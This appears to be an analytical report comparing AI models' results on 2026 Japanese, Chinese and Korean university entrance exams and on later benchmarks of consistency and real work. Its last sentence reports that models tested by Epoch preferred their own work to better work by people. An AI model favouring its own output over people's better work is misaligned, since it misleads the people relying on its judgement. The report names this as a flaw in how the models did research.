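Japanese was probably another weakness. In the sciences, GPT-5.2 Thinking's published total, excluding the Common Test, implies that it lost about 43 marks on the second-stage exam. It lost none in mathematics, about 12 in English and fewer than 12 in physics and chemistry together, assuming those were its two science papers. It therefore lost at least 19 of the 80 marks in Japanese, for a score of at most about 76%, compared with 90% on the Common Test.

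The graders' comments are more useful than Nikkei's explanation, which attributed the differences to each model's training data and characteristics. Nikkei may be right, but its explanation doesn't show why a model that scored 97 on multiple-choice Japanese history did so badly on a world history exam.

### What the graders marked down

The graders thought GPT-5.2 Thinking's world history answers showed the necessary knowledge but linked their points poorly. News On Japan's *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Applicants of Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* likewise reports that the model had extensive knowledge but was less able to organize it in a written answer.

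Suppose students have to write an essay on how silver from the Americas changed trade with China. A weak answer states that Spain mined silver in the Andes, that Spanish ships carried it to Manila, and that the Ming dynasty collected taxes in silver. Each statement is correct, but the answer doesn't explain how they are related. A strong answer explains that Chinese taxes created demand for silver, which made it worth more in China than in Europe, so merchants shipped it across the Pacific to buy silk and porcelain. On a multiple-choice exam, both students could recognize the correct statements and get the same mark.

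황 reports that LifePrompt and the teachers saw three related faults in the models' essays: the wrong choice of information, poor construction, and misjudgment of the question's purpose. An essay that includes every available fact about silver has less room for the causes that earn marks.

GPT-5.2 Thinking also lost marks for exceeding the character limit. Language models generate text in pieces that can each contain several characters, which makes exact counting difficult. A model can count with a program if it has access to one, or it can aim well below the limit. Asia Business Daily does not report how many marks GPT-5.2 Thinking lost this way. If it lost many, its 25% in world history partly reflects a mistake that a better prompt could have prevented.

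Toshin's staff noticed a different fault in the models' Japanese history answers. Candidates must read historical documents and describe the period in historians' terms, but the models tended to summarize the documents. For example, farmers might complain in a document that a local warrior was forcing them to cut timber. A summary would repeat the complaint, while a good answer would explain that land stewards appointed by the shogunate, called *jitō*, were taking control of private estates, called *shōen*. The model may well know both terms and still not use them, because neither appears in the document.

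The models had trouble both reading and drawing figures. Toshin found that they struggled to read information from diagrams, and VietNamNet reports a similar difficulty with charts in LifePrompt's test. On a mathematics question where candidates had to draw a region of the plane, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the formulas for the region but did not draw it. A chat model mainly produces text, so it usually has to write a program or use an image tool to draw.

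The graders were more positive about the models' reasoning. Teachers who had marked the 2025 answers told Nikkei that the written arguments were much better this time. They particularly praised the mathematics of OpenAI's model, whose predecessor had made mistakes in its explanations and left out steps. Graders quoted in 鉅亨網's *從不及格到榜首！ChatGPT拿下東大京大狀元 全面超越人類最高分* called the problem-solving quite complete, but thought some essays lacked the depth and nuance of a human point of view.

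### How the Common Test changed the April order

Toshin ranked the models on the second-stage exam alone, while LifePrompt also counted Common Test scores. This difference accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro in the sciences.

Scaled to 110 marks, the January averages of GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro become

0.969 × 110 = 106.59 and 0.914 × 110 = 100.54

Subtracting them from the science totals leaves

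503.59 − 106.59 = 397 and 496.54 − 100.54 = 396

Both results are whole numbers, as expected if the teachers gave whole marks. This would be unlikely if LifePrompt had used other Common Test scores. The same method works for the humanities, where press reports give GPT-5.2 Thinking's total as either 452 or 453. A total of 452.59 would give 452 if truncated and 453 if rounded, and it leaves exactly 346.

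| Second-stage exam only (440 marks) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 397 (90.2%) | 396 (90.0%) |
| Humanities | 346 (78.6%) | about 360 (82%) |

On the written exam alone, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were one mark apart in the sciences, and Gemini led by about 14 marks in the humanities. A one-mark gap is too small to rank them, since a teacher could easily give or withhold a mark on a single essay. Gemini also scored higher than GPT-5.2 in Toshin's study, so the two studies largely agree about these two companies' models.

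Claude's position is harder to explain, because Claude finished ahead of GPT-5.2 in Toshin's study but behind it in LifePrompt's. The Common Test can't account for that reversal. Claude's January average of about 91% was worth about 100 of the 110 Common Test marks, almost the same as Gemini's. In LifePrompt's results, that leaves Claude Opus 4.5 with at most about 353 out of 440 on the science papers, or 80%, at least ten percentage points behind GPT-5.2 Thinking.

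### Newer versions of Claude and Gemini

The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is the most likely reason for Claude's rise. Toshin's headline links the score of almost 90% to Natural Sciences III. If that was Claude's science score, the newer model scored nearly ten points higher than the older one did at best. That would be a large gain for a model released less than three months later, but o1's mark in mathematics shows how quickly scores on this kind of exam can change. An almost correct solution can earn few marks, so a modest improvement in accuracy can raise the score a lot.

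Google's update was probably less important. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a release date of 19 February, six days before the exam, and a score of 155.1 on its capabilities index (confidence interval 152.5 to 163.0). The update moved Google from just behind GPT-5.2 to just over a point ahead, but the two models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Gemini 3.0 Pro had already matched or beaten GPT-5.2 Thinking on the second-stage papers.

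Nobody gave both versions of Claude the same questions under the same conditions, so different test conditions could account for some of the apparent improvement.

### Input format and graders

Typed questions should have helped Claude more than the others, especially on the vertically printed Japanese paper. But Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks in physics and the best mark in Japanese history working entirely from images. It can't have had trouble reading the page throughout the exam, and such trouble is unlikely to explain all of a gap of ten points or more.

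Toshin ranked GPT-5.2 last, even though its character limits probably helped the model, if they affected the ranking at all. LifePrompt's graders penalized GPT-5.2 for answers that were too long, and a clear limit in the prompt should make that mistake less common.

The two groups of graders may have judged the same work differently. Kawai Juku's teachers gave GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro full marks on the science mathematics paper. If the drawing question was part of the exam's mathematics, it must have been on that paper, because all three of Toshin's models got full marks on the humanities paper. In that case, either the two January models drew the region, or Kawai Juku's teachers accepted a description of it and were more lenient than a marker who required a drawing.

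A generally strict or lenient grader would move all three scores without changing their order. The order would change only if the graders disagreed about faults that one model had more than the others, such as GPT-5.2 Thinking's disorganized essays. There is little sign of this in the humanities, where GPT-5.2 scored at least 80% with Toshin and 78.6% with Kawai Juku, a gap that could be as little as six marks. A difference in graders also doesn't easily explain Claude's rise in the sciences, because answers there are mostly calculations and leave less room for judgement.

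Each cram school could mark the other's set of answers, without knowing which model wrote them, to test directly how much the graders influenced the scores. Having Claude Opus 4.5 answer Toshin's typed questions would separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the new format.

### Reasoning effort

GPT-5.2 may also have done worse in Toshin's study because it spent less time on the questions. The January times suggest that GPT-5.2 Thinking needed roughly 40 to 60 minutes for multiple-choice mathematics. In February, the models Toshin tested finished the University of Tokyo's much harder mathematics exam in less than 20 minutes.

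Toshin calls the model only GPT-5.2, which could mean the quick Instant version or Thinking at a lower effort setting. Typed text may also have saved some time. But if Toshin used a faster setting, GPT-5.2 did without the extra reasoning that probably helped it in January. Its science score fits this explanation, falling from 90.2% in Kawai Juku's results to less than 90% in Toshin's, even though typed questions should have been easier to read. The drop could be less than a point or as much as ten, so lower effort might explain much of GPT-5.2's last place or hardly any of it.

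## June to December 2026: later models and other national exams

OpenAI led the newest models on the January exam for about five weeks, until Claude Opus 4.6 came first in Toshin's test at the end of February. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each led or shared the lead on independent rankings. By November, the best models from all three were getting full marks in the main subjects of South Korea's entrance exam, so it could no longer rank them.

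### Successors and index leaders

The table lists the main successors to the January models. "By" means testers were already using the model that month, so it may have been released earlier.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) |
| May to August | GPT-5.6 (by July) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (by June) | Claude Opus 4.8 (by June), Claude Fable 5 (by July), Claude Opus 5 (by August) |
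| September and October | GPT-6 Astra (around 1 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (by October) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) | Claude Fable 5.1 (by September), Claude Opus 5.5 (by October) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Gemini 4 Carbon (by November) | Claude Fable 5.2 (early November) |

When LifePrompt and Nikkei published GPT-5.2 Thinking's results on the Tokyo and Kyoto exams on 27 April, GPT-5.5 was already four days old.

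On the Artificial Analysis index, the three January models had been within two points of each other. Claude Opus 5 was first on 6 August, with 63 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on a harder set of tests, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November with 65 points. These scores can't be compared across months because Artificial Analysis kept changing the tests.

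Fable 5.2's lead depended on reasoning effort, as GPT-5.2 Thinking's may have in January. Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 was ahead only at its maximum setting. At the extra-high setting, it tied with its main rivals at 62.

The Epoch Capabilities Index had a different order in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at 169, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 20 points above GPT-5.2, a gain over eleven months that is roughly five times the widest gap between any two of the three January models, which was about four points.

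### The gaokao in June

China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, takes place in June. On 24 June, Yangcheng Evening News (2026), a newspaper in Guangdong province, published eight models' results on that year's questions. The American models were Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Chinese models were iFlytek's Spark X2, Qwen 3.7 Max, Doubao 2.1 Turbo, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

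The newspaper described its method in more detail than the press reports of the January test did. It used the best version of each model on the web, set its reasoning mode to the highest level and gave every model the same prompt. Each model had one attempt, with no follow-up questions and no editing. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and worked solutions without knowing which model had written them.

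Candidates in Guangdong choose between a physics track and a history track. Everyone takes Chinese, mathematics and English, which carry 450 of the 750 marks. The newspaper added chemistry and biology to the physics track, and politics and geography to the history track.

| Place | Physics track | History track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2 (708 each) | Spark X2 (at least 700) |
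| 2 | – | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro |
| 4 | Doubao 2.1 Turbo | Doubao 2.1 Turbo |
| 5 | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |

A score of 708 would put a human candidate among the top scorers whose results Guangdong withholds from the public. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on one track and came fifth on the other, although the two tracks share 60% of the marks. It must have lost ground to Spark X2 in history, politics and geography. Claude Opus 4.5 had also done poorly in geography in January, but this could be a coincidence, since the newspaper's article does not give Claude's marks by subject.

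Small deductions by the teachers could separate the models. The best essay, by Qwen, earned 57 marks out of 60, losing one for its length of 1,228 characters and two for an ordinary theme and a weak ending. The worst, by GLM-5.2, still earned 53 after the teachers marked it down for familiar examples, a lack of specific cases and shallow argument. On the last mathematics question, Spark X2 lost two of 17 marks for using a symbol from university mathematics. A prompt that limited the model to school methods might have saved those two marks, which would have put Spark X2 alone in first place.

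The test had other weaknesses. The newspaper pieced the questions together from copies online, and used Shandong province's geography paper because it did not have all of Guangdong's. It does not say whether it blocked web search, which matters more when the questions are already online. It tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro. Gemini still beat ChatGPT on both tracks, so a stronger Google model might have finished even higher.

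### The Korean exam in November

South Korea held its College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) on 19 November. Jung, a reporter at The Korea Times, uploaded the papers to three AI products and checked their answers against the official key. Jung's test had 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions. The mathematics questions included all three optional sections, though a human candidate takes only one.

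A paid version of Claude, running Opus 5.5 at high effort, answered all 74 questions correctly, by its own estimate in less than five minutes. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 right. The free version of ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions. It got two wrong and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed.

Part of the difference may have come from how well each system read the files. According to Claude's output, the formulas arrived as garbled text, so it turned the pages into images and worked from those. It also used Python to list every combination in two probability questions and check its answers. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph in the PDFs. Jung does not explain ChatGPT's 12 unconfirmed answers, but unreadable formulas are a plausible reason.

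The Korean broadcaster JTBC ran a similar comparison on the Korean-language paper. *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (Kim, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 56 questions correctly in about two minutes, while the free version of ChatGPT scored 76 out of 100 and the free version of Gemini also made mistakes.

### Why a paid model and a free one do not rank two companies

Anyone who read only these two reports might conclude that Anthropic was far ahead of OpenAI. But other people gave OpenAI's models the same mathematics exam under different conditions:

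| Product | Conditions | Mathematics result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Paid, high effort | 46 of 46 questions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | KSAT AI Benchmark | Full marks |
| ChatGPT | Photographs from smart glasses | 90 of 100 marks |
| ChatGPT | Free version, uploaded PDF | 32 of 46 questions |

The GPT-6.2 results come from the KSAT AI Benchmark, a private project that tests models on the Korean exam. HeadTopics' *2027학년도 수능 AI 부정행위 우려, 온디바이스 기술이 해결책이다* reports that five models got full marks in Korean, English and mathematics: the two from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. The smart-glasses result comes from Segye Ilbo's *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득*, whose reporter photographed the 30 questions of one candidate's mathematics paper one at a time. ChatGPT got three of them wrong, and it scored 84 on the Korean paper, partly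 because the long passages did not fit in the picture.

The gap in Jung's test has two parts:

Opus 5.5 − free ChatGPT = (Opus 5.5 − GPT-6.2 Astra) + (GPT-6.2 Astra − free ChatGPT)

Only the first part compares the two companies' strong models, and in mathematics it was zero because both got full marks. The whole gap of 14 questions came from the second part, which combines the difference between OpenAI's paid and free products with the way each product received the questions. A company has to pay for the computing its free users consume, so it has a reason to give them a smaller model or less reasoning, and how much it holds back is a business decision. The free score matters to a student who won't pay for a subscription, but it is weak evidence of which company has the better technology.

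A fairer test would have been easy to arrange, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before the exam. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying the model was available for $20 a month.

Settings can produce even larger score gaps for a single model. In December 2025 a team at Sogang University in Seoul gave ten models 50 hard mathematics questions from Korean, Indian and Japanese entrance exams. Sim reports in *수능 문제 AI에 풀게했더니… 제미나이 92점·국내 AI 20점대* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84 and GPT-5.1 scored 80, while a model from the Korean company LG scored in the 20s. LG, which had an obvious interest in a better result, then ran its model on the 20 CSAT questions in the set and got an average of 88.75%, or nearly 18 correct. The choice of questions cannot explain the difference, because a score in the 20s means the model had answered at most 14 of all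 50 questions correctly.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The Korean exam became saturated within about a year. In November 2025 a team at Yonsei University gave that month's exam to the free versions of four chatbots. SBS's *'AI 수험생' 어느 대학 갈 수 있을까…챗GPT 수능 성적 압도적 높아* reports that ChatGPT came first overall but scored only 53 out of 100 in Korean and 19 out of 50 in Physics I. The head of a cram school thought none of the four chatbots' results would be likely to earn a place at a good university.

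Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra got all 450 marks on the same exam, including Physics I. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 at 448.5, GPT-5.4 at 448, Claude Fable 5.1 at 447.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 445. Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from comparing the free products tested then with the strongest models available, and the questions may have been in the newer models' training data. All five models scored within five marks of the maximum, and one question is usually worth two to four marks.

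The scores were very close, but the models differed in efficiency. GPT-6 Astra used 357,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 562,000.

The ceiling effect is stronger still when every leading model is this close to full marks. If one model has a 99% chance of answering each question correctly and another has 99.5%, the second makes half as many mistakes, which would matter to anyone using it thousands of times a day. On Jung's 74 questions, the first would get full marks 48% of the time and the second 69%, so they would often tie. The gap between them would reach two standard errors only after about 2,400 questions, or more than 30 tests of that length.

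Scores on harder benchmarks also neared the maximum. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, according to Latent Space. GPT-5.2 had scored 17% on an earlier version of that level at the start of the year.

### Private questions and changing tests

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its index because the test was saturated. It also raised the weight of private test material, which developers cannot see, from 20% of the index to 40%. TRT Haber reports that the company raised this to 45% three days later.

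Private questions guard against training to the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare such training to teaching a high-school student to the SAT, the American admissions exam, because the student's score rises more than their ability. The questions in a national exam are new on the day but become public soon afterwards, so they offer this protection only once.

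Keeping the questions private makes a test harder to check, though, because outsiders have little chance of finding errors. Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the answer key of another of its tests in the same update, and Epoch AI judged three of four benchmarks it had recently reviewed to be flawed.

Changing the tests can also change the ranking. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 to Claude Fable 5.1's 66. After the 4 September update, the scores were 55 and 57, and after the next update both models had 53. All this happened in about a week, and neither company released another model in that time.

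An index is a weighted average, so its result depends on how much weight each skill gets. TRT Haber reports that Fable 5.1 was stronger in knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra was stronger in software work and in automating office procedures. If each led by ten points in its own area, Fable would lead the index by five points with three-quarters of the weight on its area and by two points with 60%. With equal weights, they would tie.

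### Tests of consistency

On most exams, a lucky guess earns the same marks as a correct answer reached by a reliable method. Some newer tests repeat each task and give credit only if the model is right every time. If a model has probability *p* of completing a task and tries it *k* times independently, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and every time with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 50% and *k* is 8, these probabilities are 99.6% and 0.4%.

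The two measures gave very different results on an accounting benchmark from Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work. *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the best model on the lenient measure, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, fully solved 21.5% of tasks at least once in eight tries. The best on the strict measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 2.6% on all eight. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution on any try.

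GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a different test, in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would need a 91% chance of answering correctly on each attempt. It could also have been right every time on 62.5% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. Users could then learn which jobs to avoid, whereas if errors were equally likely on every question, they would have to check every answer.

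### Tests of real work

Exam questions state exactly what to do, while much paid work starts with a vague request and a folder of files. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The rates were rising quickly, as the best model had managed only 2.5% when the index began. GPT-5.5 had scored 446.5 out of 450 on the Korean exam, according to OhmyNews' *3년 전 수능, AI로 의대 합격?* (2026), but that score was no guide to how often it could finish a freelance job.

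Artificial Analysis built a private test of this kind, AA-Briefcase, from projects that would take people several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led the test but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources, and a busy manager could easily overlook those mistakes.

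In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt per task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at about 65%.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. If Epoch used 11 tasks again, a 50-point difference on one task would change the average by only 4.5 points, so Fable 5.2 must have done better on several tasks.

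In OpenAI's launch figures, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The two scores come from slightly different sets of tasks, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat Epoch's 17-point gap as a general measure of Anthropic's lead.

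Mowshowitz suggests that Astra's result at Epoch may have been weaker because the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants. Hong also found faults in the models' research work that a multiple-choice exam would not reveal. The models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They preferred their own work to better work by people.
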